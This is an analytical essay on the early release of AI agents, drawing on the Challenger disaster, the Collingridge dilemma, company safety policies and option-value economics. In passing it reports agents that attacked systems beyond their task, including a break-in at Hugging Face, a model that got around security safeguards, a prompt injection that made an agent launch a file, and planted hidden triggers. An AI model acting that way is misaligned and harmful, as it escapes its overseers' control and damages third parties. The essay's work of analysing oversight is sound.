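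Hoffman (2026) wrote in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not want to join such a pact, and that cutthroat competition seemed to come naturally to technology executives. The companies did sign a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay. By then Amodei was arguing that only legislation could ensure that every company complied.

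David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dared Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Both companies did delay training that autumn. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. The delays met part of Sacks's challenge, and they show that companies facing competition have more freedom to slow down than the claim that "somebody else will do it" suggests. However, the companies decided separately, and OpenAI did so after an internal model had got around security safeguards.

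In November, Sacks objected that large labs could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's proposed rules while businesses with many small custom models could not. This is a serious objection to applying such rules to every model, but not to an agreement among a few large developers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

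Competition from China limits what an agreement among American companies could achieve. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. In November he estimated that this lead was rarely more than six to twelve months, and that the gaps between American companies were rarely more than a few months. By these estimates, American companies could have held back together for several months without losing their lead over China.

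These appeals concerned the pace of the strongest models and followed a serious incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. A 2024 pact to withhold computer use would have raised similar antitrust problems, and there was much less alarm to motivate it, so Anthropic had reason to doubt that rivals would agree. Anthropic could still have waited alone, as it had with the first Claude.

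## The case that early release makes autonomy normal and hard to withdraw

Some critics accept most of the case for early release but reject premise 5, the claim that releasing weak agents does not itself make the later risks worse. They argue that people get used to a weak agent and reorganise their work around it. When a dangerous model arrives, people keep the same habits and let it have permissions that nobody would have granted it on its own merits.

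Early release could make autonomy hard to withdraw in more than one way. A company might lower its standards because nothing has gone wrong yet, or it might see the danger but find that it can no longer afford to stop.

### How NASA came to accept a failing seal

The idea that success can lower a standard comes from Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On 28 January 1986, cold stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of a booster rocket. Hot gas escaped from the booster and destroyed the shuttle 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan expected to find misconduct, but when she examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations, she found that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules.

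Each booster joint had a primary O-ring and a backup. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1997) describes how engineers disagreed as early as 1980 about whether the backup would work if the primary ring failed late in ignition. NASA still approved the boosters as an acceptable risk, and the first flight in 1981 appeared to confirm that judgement. From then on, engineers treated trouble with the joint as something to fix rather than a reason to redesign it.

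The design did not allow for erosion of the rings. When hot gas first eroded one, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and NASA kept flying the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which Vaughan helped to research after NASA lost a second shuttle, identifies this decision as the turning point. Engineers could now compare new damage with an accepted case. If the next case was a little worse and the shuttle came back, that case joined the record of acceptable damage, which the board compared to an elastic waistband.

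In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings did not stop this. Flights with erosion were followed by flights with little or none, which convinced engineers they had solved the problem. They discounted some of the worst incidents as freak events and saw ordinary erosion so often that it became routine. In January 1985, after three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, gas burned past a primary ring and reached the backup. The joint had nearly failed, but the backup was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida, so nobody hurried to study the effect of temperature.

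A year later the forecast was for 22°F. Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against a launch for the first time. Its engineers had to argue from the same data they had used to justify earlier launches, and those data included a leak at 75°F, which made cold look like a poor explanation for the leaks. NASA challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. Because erosion had been accepted for years, the engineers in effect had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

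Vaughan also blamed pressure from budgets and schedules, and what she called structural secrecy. NASA's senior reviewers knew about the erosion, but they relied on the project teams to tell them how serious it was.

The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss before Challenger's last flight were weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A vehicle with a 4% chance of destruction on each flight would have about a 38% chance of completing 24 flights in a row.

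### Rehberger's warning about agents

Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He had earlier used a web page to make Anthropic's agent download and launch a file. He starts from the security engineering principle that other software has to check a language model's output before it takes effect, because the model may ignore its instructions, lose track of the context or follow an attacker's instructions. Rehberger thinks companies increasingly skip these checks. Usually nothing goes wrong, and they relax further because "it worked last time". Temporary shortcuts become normal practice, and eventually people forget why they had the safeguards.

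Agents had already formatted hard drives and wiped a production database by accident, but Rehberger worried more about attackers. An attacker might plant a hidden trigger that makes a model run malicious code on certain days. Because many products depend on the same few models, one such attack could hit many companies at once. Willison, who recommended the essay, had long wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused headline-grabbing economic harm.

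Vaughan's account fits attacks better than it fits accidents. Agents carry out millions of tasks, so a good record is fairly strong evidence about their ordinary mistakes, much stronger than 24 shuttle flights could provide. That record is poor evidence about attacks, because criminals had little reason to target the early previews.

NASA, though, had departed from its own written design, while Rehberger judges companies by a principle that security engineers believe in rather than by the companies' own rules. The restrictions that companies announced at launch, such as Operator's requests for confirmation before significant actions, are closer to NASA's written design. Relaxing them is not always a mistake, since a model that misreads fewer screens may need fewer confirmations. The charge of normalization applies when a company relaxes a rule because nothing has gone wrong, without checking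 whether the risk has fallen.

Defenders of early release can reply that familiarity also makes people better supervisors. Someone who has watched a weak agent send an email to the wrong person learns to check the recipient, and will be better prepared for a strong agent than someone who has never used an agent. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues more broadly that AI is a tool people can stay in control of without drastic policy interventions.

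This reply is convincing for errors that users see often. As agents improve, errors become rarer and users get less practice at catching them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is right most of the time. Whether users still read permission prompts is therefore a better measure of their supervision than how long they have used the agent. Although NASA's engineers knew the booster joint very well, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that they understood what was happening to it but never why.

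### Dependence

People can become dependent on AI agents even when they see the risk clearly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a distant outcome in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, but several of the pressures it describes could make agents hard to withdraw much sooner. A firm that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Firms that expect to automate a job stop training people to do it, which leaves them with little choice but to automate it. As more people use AI, those who refuse to use it end up at a disadvantage, much like people who go to court without a lawyer.

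Suppose an accounts office has five clerks and starts using an agent to draft payments. In the first month the clerks check every draft, and they would lose only an afternoon's work if they switched the agent off. Two years later three clerks have left and suppliers expect payment within a day. If the office switched the agent off now, it would need months to recruit replacements. The office, the agent's developer and the investors who funded its expansion would all object to a withdrawal. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have an incentive to resist some regulation to protect future profits, and that economic power can be used to gain political influence.

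Ordinary users would object too. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) observes that people quickly make new tools part of daily life and then expect better ones.

The more customers depend on an agent, the more evidence its company needs to justify pausing it. If the company suspects a fault that would do $1 billion of damage, and a pause costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile once the chance that the fault is real exceeds 1%. If customers have come to rely on the agent and a pause costs $300 million, the chance has to exceed 30%. Wider use would also increase the possible damage, which should make everyone more cautious. But the company loses revenue during a pause, while other people may suffer much of the damage, so it has a financial incentive to keep the agent running.

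One reply is that people don't come to depend on an agent that fails three tasks in five. They depend on agents once agents work well, and would do so with or without an earlier preview. This seems largely right for the first users of computer use and Operator, but it applies less well to decisions people make in anticipation of better agents. A firm can stop training clerks because it believes a good agent is coming, and a preview that improves every few months gives it reason to believe that.

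Defenders can also point out that dangerous products do get withdrawn. NASA sometimes stopped shuttle launches for months to correct a serious fault, and for almost three years after Challenger. It stopped them again after losing Columbia in 2003, even though the International Space Station relied on the shuttle to deliver its crews, so dependence didn't make withdrawal impossible. But the long suspensions followed the deaths of two crews, and the shorter ones dealt with faults that plainly threatened the vehicle. Vaughan found that NASA kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. If companies treat agents the same way, they will withdraw them for a glaring fault but keep selling them despite a long series of ambiguous ones.

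### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

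Supporters of iterative deployment want to release agents because nobody can foresee all the harms, while critics fear that people will learn about the harms too late to act. Wide use reveals the harms but also entrenches the technology, so it's hard to get the knowledge without the entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic and social life. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds that users develop social practices around a technology, so changing it later costs money and reduces public acceptance.

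Much therefore depends on how soon a particular harm appears. OpenAI found misdirected emails in a test of 100 requests, before any customers used the agent. A gradual loss of skill among accounts clerks would not show up in such a test, and might not be obvious until the clerks were gone.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, keeping alternatives available, and managing entrenchment as it develops, rather than simply waiting. He also preferred systems made of many small units to those that depend on a few large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses that he did not consider it insurmountable.

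By these standards the first previews look fairly good. Few people had access, and Operator ran on OpenAI's own machines, so the company could change it or switch it off overnight. Changes to customers' procedures, and any technical standards that other companies build on, would be hard to reverse. A company following Collingridge's advice would have to track those as well as the agent's errors.

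Early release might make control easier if small harms build support for regulation before large ones occur. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, give two discouraging precedents. Steam-age industrialists said their machines were changing too fast for rules to keep up, and boiler explosions were still often killing people at the start of the twentieth century. Juries did not return landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube over their social media platforms until 2026, after years of harm to young people. Boiler explosions were highly visible, so visibility alone does not bring quick regulation. Washington did respond to the agent incidents of 2026 within months, but mostly by asking for more disclosure.

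### Why nobody decides to hand over control

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote of NASA's launch decisions that "taken one at a time, each decision seemed correct". Critics expect decisions about agents to follow the same pattern. A company allows an agent to read email, then to draft replies, and later to send routine ones. Each permission adds a little to the last, and nobody ever asks whether the agent should run the office's correspondence.

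Mitchell and colleagues describe a scale that helps show how this works. At the lowest level, a program only displays a model's output. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of a program, selects tools and decides how to use them, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They argue that risks to people grow as users cede more control, and that developers should stop short of full autonomy. They focus more on where to stop than on how people drift towards that point. But each level adds only a little to the one below and offers something useful, so there is always a case for going one step further.

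It is also hard to tell when an agent has reached the top of the scale. When Willison tried Anthropic's agent in 2024, it compiled and ran small programs, which comes close to the scale's description of a fully autonomous agent. But elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues reserve the term for systems that can write and run code beyond predefined constraints, and Willison had confined the agent to a container. Almost as soon as the agent was released, people could reasonably have disagreed about whether it was fully autonomous.

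Responsibility is just as hard to locate. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* discusses what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which responsibility for a collective decision spreads across so many people that nobody acts. It argues that the necessary knowledge is scattered too. With an agent, the developer knows what the model can do, an outside software firm knows which accounts the agent can reach, and the customer knows what work it does. The combination may be dangerous without any of them being able to notice.

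Kulveit and colleagues take this argument furthest. They argue that people could lose control without a sudden jump in capability or a plot by AI systems, even if each system does what its users ask. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection matters because a bad accident or a political backlash could interrupt the spread of agents and force the explicit decision that gradual adoption avoids.

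Organisations can also schedule such decisions for themselves. NASA held a formal review before every launch that was meant to be adversarial, but reviewers repeatedly approved flying with erosion. They depended on the project teams' own analysis, and past flights had become the standard for judging the next one. After Columbia, NASA set up an engineering centre to go back to the start of the shuttle programme and re-examine recurring faults that engineers had judged safe. An AI company could similarly ask each year whether it would approve its current agent, with all its permissions, if this were its first release.

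### Marcus's call for a recall

On 10 October 2026, Gary Marcus responded to news of a fairly serious incident involving Anthropic's agents, which followed a series of others at OpenAI. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the current generation of agents could not be trusted and should come off the market until companies could fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". He wanted the Trump administration to order a temporary recall, and compared the administration's request for more disclosure to asking criminals for monthly reports on their crimes.

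The comparison works only if agents can be repaired. Engineers know how good brakes behave, and a carmaker can fit new ones within days. If nobody knows how to stop agents from obeying hostile text or working around restrictions, a temporary recall could last for years and would amount to a ban. Marcus might accept a ban, but he would then have to argue for one, which is harder than arguing for a temporary recall.

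A car recall also removes the cars that are causing the danger, but some of the worst AI incidents of 2026 involved agents that companies were testing. These included the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, and taking products off the market would not have prevented that breach. A recall would be a reasonable precaution if the products had the same faults as the agents being tested, but it would have to cover internal use to deal with the whole problem.

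American regulators can legally order a recall of unsafe cars, but Marcus doesn't name a law that would let the administration recall agents. Drivers can also rent another car during a recall. Marcus wants to withdraw a whole class of product at once, which would leave firms that had let their clerks go with no substitute. An agent that runs on a company's own machines would be easier to recall than a car, because the company can switch it off without collecting anything from customers, but nobody can do this with a model that people have already downloaded.

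### What critics have to prove

Showing that agents are hard to withdraw wouldn't be enough to prove the critics right, because people also keep products that are useful, and a government that refused to recall agents might have weighed the risks correctly. Better evidence would come from comparing how a company responded to similar faults at different times. If it stopped or narrowed a preview because of one fault, but later, once customers relied on the established product, left it running despite an equally serious fault, their dependence would be the likely explanation.

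To show that early release normalized autonomy, critics need evidence of why companies relaxed their restrictions. Early release worked as its defenders predicted if companies usually relaxed them after tests showed that an agent had become safer. Vaughan's account fits better if they did so after a few months without incidents, or because users found the restrictions annoying.

Critics also have to show that early release made things worse than late release would have. A strong agent that first appeared in 2026 would also have created dependence, probably faster, and among people who had never seen an agent fail. Critics have a stronger case if the alternative is closed trials, which would not change the habits of millions of people. But they would still need to show that the extra dependence and lower standards did more harm than the lessons from public use prevented.

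## The case for release under conditions stated in advance

Some people agree that public use teaches developers things that testing misses, but also think a company with customers will find it hard to withdraw an agent. They therefore want the company to set conditions for access before launch. It would give the agent to a few people, admit more only after publishing evidence that the agent was safe enough, and reduce access if particular warning signs appeared.

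This position relies on stopping conditions, which are observable events, stated in advance, that would lead a company to halt, narrow or withdraw a release. The company must set them before launch, when it has no customers to lose or past decisions to defend. Setting them later risks the problem Vaughan found at NASA, where engineers who had approved years of flights with damaged seals ended up having to prove that the next flight was dangerous.

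AI companies already accept a version of this idea for catastrophes. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. All the policies METR studied for the first edition in 2024 used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The middle position would add similar limits for the everyday harms of agents.

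### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried something close to this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. Because the company feared misuse, it published only the smallest version in February and promised to discuss the decision again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought the fears overblown or disingenuous. Some suspected a publicity stunt, and one AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model.

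By 2025 OpenAI partly agreed with those critics. It described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed that caution to the old expectation that AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had been closely involved in the discussions about the release, replied in March 2025 that this expectation had played no part. He considered the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one.

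Brundage has the stronger argument. A series of releases with a review along the way is iterative deployment in any ordinary sense. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody could be sure of that in February 2019, and a precaution can be reasonable even if it later proves unnecessary.

His larger worry was that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof onto anyone who wanted to hold a model back. This reading is a little harsh, since OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But OpenAI did not say in the post what evidence would stop a release.

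The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, as is always the case at launch. Suppose a company tests an agent on 100 tasks and sees no serious errors. An agent that makes serious errors on 3% of tasks would still pass that test about 5% of the time. The company can widen access on this result if critics have to prove danger. But if the company has to show with 95% confidence that the agent makes fewer than one serious error per thousand tasks, it needs about 3,000 tasks without a serious error.

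Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, because some of its systems might differ greatly from their predecessors. A large change is a reason to return to staged release, in which a small group uses the model first and the company evaluates the results before giving a larger group access.

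### What the launch statements left out

OpenAI never said how much misuse of GPT-2 would make it stop, but it set a date for a review. Anthropic's launch statement for computer use and OpenAI's for Operator included no review date, no level of capability at which the early phase would end, and no rate of harm at which the company would reduce access. OpenAI said it would bring Operator to more subscribers once it was confident in the agent's safety and usability, without saying what would make it confident.

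Both companies already had measures they could have used to set conditions. They were reporting OSWorld scores, so either could have promised a public review when its agent matched the students' 72.36%. OpenAI had counted errors in 100 typical requests and could have promised to repeat the count before each expansion. Because of the upcoming American elections of November 2024, Anthropic steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. It gave no date or test for lifting those limits, even though the election date was known.

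A company has a fair excuse for not stating a maximum harm rate in advance, since it can't choose a sensible limit for a product nobody has used yet. But it doesn't need to know anything about the product to set a review date.

### What happened when the risk ratings rose

The closest thing to a condition in either launch was Anthropic's remark that it was better to introduce computer use "while models still only need" the safeguards of AI Safety Level 2. Seven months later, in May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for weapons of mass destruction. It continued to offer computer use, still as a beta, on that model and then on stronger ones, including Claude Fable 5.

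Anthropic broke no promise by continuing to offer computer use with later models. It had explained why it was starting in October 2024, and it had always expected later models to use computers too. But it had also warned that computer use "might exacerbate" the risks of models that needed level 3 or 4 safeguards. Once it had such a model, the argument that models were still weak no longer applied, and it had never published a test for deciding whether to continue.

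OpenAI reached a similar point in July 2025, when it built its agent into ChatGPT. The new agent was the first product it rated High for biological and chemical risk. It called the rating a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. On the same day, it made the agent available to subscribers paying $20 a month as well as those paying $200. Its earlier agent, Operator, had been limited to the $200 subscribers.

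Anthropic and OpenAI can reply that they strengthened their safeguards as their models became more capable. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic could deploy a model that was far enough below the danger thresholds, or one that had passed them if the level 3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic says these include classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and tighter security against theft. OpenAI also added monitoring for biological misuse to its agent. Adding protection is often a better response to a warning sign than stopping, and supporters of release conditions need not make withdrawal the consequence of every condition.

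This is a good defence as far as weapons are concerned. But a classifier that recognises questions about pathogens won't stop an agent from emailing the wrong person or paying the wrong bill. The ratings measured how much a model could contribute to a catastrophe, so they couldn't show whether an agent's ordinary mistakes had become rare enough for ten times as many users.

### Two halts in 2026

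Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later it cut off everyone's access to both, because the American government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using the models and it couldn't check nationality in real time. The order didn't give specific details of the security concern, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

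Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

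Anthropic therefore had a legal duty to withdraw the models, but its own policy had not required it to, and nobody had said in advance what kind of bypass would lead to such an order. If Anthropic is right that the bypass was minor, which it had an obvious interest in saying, the government shut down a model for something much weaker models could do. A trigger stated in advance can be nearly as arbitrary if it is badly chosen. A rule requiring withdrawal whenever somebody got around a safeguard would have had the same result, and would have applied again within weeks.

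Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed scoring each bypass on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe cases, such as a bypass that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to begin deploying countermeasures immediately, but did not promise to withdraw the model.

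In November Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Some headlines confused the release pause with a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that the training delay left the current models available. The release pause applied only to new models, so nobody lost an agent they were already using.

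Amodei described Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, but a rule may have played some part. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy that month, but does not specify which part or what effect this had. When Amodei announced the release pause, he did not say how good the classifiers would have to be before releases resumed. Outsiders will therefore have to take Anthropic's word that the classifiers are good enough when the pause ends, just as they had to take OpenAI's word when it restored access to the internal model it had paused.

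Pausing its next release did not obviously hurt Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that investors will always punish a company for caution.

### What the companies' policies require

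The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 contains no stopping condition for agents as products. The policy covers what Anthropic calls catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so it would not cover an agent that misdirected thousands of payments. Its closest entry is about AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic plans to describe such systems and their risks in reports every three to six months.

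In two situations, Anthropic does commit to delaying a model that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company is under the most pressure to hurry.

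In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, which covers the November pause. But that freedom also lets a company carry on, and a stopping condition is meant to settle the choice in advance.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar gap. The April 2025 version set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not for long-range autonomy, the capability most specific to agents, which it listed as a subject for research. It also set no rate of errors or harm at which OpenAI would withdraw an agent.

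### An example of a usable rule

A usable rule needs a measure, a limit, someone independent to do the measuring, and a consequence. Suppose a company releases a browsing agent to 10,000 subscribers, who give it a million tasks a month. Before launch, the company defines a serious error as an action the user did not intend and cannot undo, and that loses money, reveals private information or sends something to the wrong person. Every month an outside evaluator draws 10,000 tasks at random from the logs and counts the serious errors. The company promises to act on the count:

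| Serious errors in 10,000 tasks | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | It may double the number of users |
| 5 to 19 | It adds no users |
| 20 or more | It halves the number of users within a week, and turns off payments and outgoing messages until a new sample has fewer than 20 |

Under these limits, the result depends mostly on the agent's error rate, not on chance. An agent that makes one serious error per thousand tasks would produce about ten in the sample, and would have only about a 3% chance of producing four or fewer and being released to more users. An agent that makes one per 5,000 tasks would pass about 95% of the time. With an agent that makes three per thousand, the evaluator would find 20 or more in about 98% of months.

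Operator would probably have failed. Even with confirmation requests, it made perhaps one serious error per 200 tasks, or 50 in a sample of this size. A company might reasonably find the limits too strict for a first trial and choose looser ones. But it would have to publish the looser limits before launch, when critics could challenge them and no customer yet depended on the product.

A limit on the error rate alone would let the total harm grow with every new user, so the company should also cap the estimated total. With a cap of 1,000 serious errors a month, an agent that makes one per 1,000 tasks could handle a million tasks a month, and an agent that makes one per 5,000 could handle five million. Once it reached the cap, the company could expand only by making the agent more reliable.

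A random sample of ordinary tasks provides little evidence about attacks, because attackers may not have targeted the agent yet. The company therefore needs a separate trigger for attacks. If a researcher shows that a web page can make the agent send money or private data without the user's approval, the company turns off that ability within a day. It restores the ability only when the evaluator can no longer make the attack work. A bypass with trivial effects would not set off this trigger, which depends on what the attack achieves.

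Johnson reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture already work inside Anthropic. Counting errors would be a different job, and it would require users to let evaluators read their tasks. Those who consented might use the agent more cautiously than those who refused. The company could also lower its error count by making the agent ask for approval at every step, until users clicked through without reading. The evaluator should therefore count an unintended action as an error even if the user approved it.

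Anthropic can write commitments this precise. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it set the goal of getting better at finding holes in its own chemical and biological safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic compared its results with those of bounties run between April and September 2026 and declared the goal met in October. But it judged its own work, and it treats such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

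### Whether thresholds can last

Anthropic's experience also provides the best argument against fixed thresholds, which is that they go out of date. Its policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they might miss new risks or be too conservative, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It revised its threshold for automated AI research twice between April and July 2026, and admits it has been hard to define.

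An outdated rule can make a company less safe. Anthropic's original policy required a full round of tests every three months, which the company found pushed its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. Anthropic once finished a round three days late to improve the quality, which technically broke the policy. It then extended the interval to six months, a change few people would consider a retreat.

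The timing of other changes is more troubling. The 2023 policy automatically required stricter safeguards for any model that reached a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly the ability to keep itself running and copy itself without human help. On 15 October 2024, a week before it launched computer use, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a checkpoint that led only to more evaluation and faster preparation. In May 2025, about a week before it launched Opus 4, it narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model.

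On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out confidently that its models had passed a threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy that set this threshold, saying it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it (Anthropic, 2026). The new version dropped the commitment to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever rivals did. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped alone, careless ones might determine how fast AI advanced.

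Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are convincing. For example, it had concluded that the level of replication it first had in mind did not call for level 3 safeguards. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic made any of the changes for convenience. But when a company loosens a threshold just before it would matter, outsiders can't easily tell whether the threshold was outdated or inconvenient.

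Limits based on harm should last longer than limits based on capability. A payment to the wrong person is the same kind of mistake whichever model makes it, but a test that is hard for one model may be easy for the next. Harm limits would still need revision as people trusted agents with larger sums, so the rules for changing them matter as much as the numbers. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A company could instead give 60 days' notice before loosening a limit, publish the evaluator's opinion of the change, and keep the old limit for any product that had already exceeded it. It could still tighten a limit immediately.

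## Economic models of learning by release versus waiting

A stopping condition is useful only if the company can still stop when the warning comes. Since the 1970s, economists have studied decisions like this, in which someone must choose whether to act now when acting might teach them something but might be irreversible. Their models can't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI were right to release agents early, but they do show which facts the answer depends on.

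### The value of keeping a choice open

Economic models of acting now versus waiting start with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which studied the development of wild land. Its central idea, quasi-option value, is the extra value of delaying an irreversible decision when better information is coming.

Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam now or decide later. Building now brings an immediate benefit of $10 million. In the long run there is an 80% chance that the dam is worth another $100 million, and a 20% chance that the lost valley makes it a $100 million mistake. Building now is therefore worth 10 + 80 − 20 = $70 million on average. If the government expects to learn nothing by waiting, building later is worth only $60 million, so it should build now. But if it will know by then whether the dam would be a mistake, it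 can build only if it wouldn't be, and waiting is worth $80 million. The $20 million that learning adds to the value of waiting is called the quasi-option value.

Quasi-option value doesn't always justify waiting. If the immediate benefit were $30 million, building now would be worth $90 million, making it the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that irreversibility is one cost to weigh against the benefits and does not rule out acting.

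Fisher and Hanemann were replying to the economist A. M. Freeman, who had pointed out that information sometimes comes only from development. An oil company, for example, may have to drill to find out whether a field holds any oil. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, but asked whether development is the only way to get the information and how much development is necessary. They thought that people usually learned about environmental costs from research, which doesn't require development. Defenders and critics of early release disagree about the same two questions when they argue over closed trials.

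### When learning comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) favour gradual adoption. In their model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, in which case some of the industries that have already adopted it cannot switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

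In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance to about 8%, and 40 years to about 3%. An industry should switch to the technology once its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage if it can't. Industries where the damage would be smallest should switch first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the industries using the technology would be unable to switch back, with damage of one to five times their output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years.

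That result is for a new technology whose annual growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's. If the advantage is 1.8 points, adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster progress calls for slower adoption. Rapid growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), they hold the damage constant instead. Adoption should then be much faster, and faster still when the technology improves more quickly.

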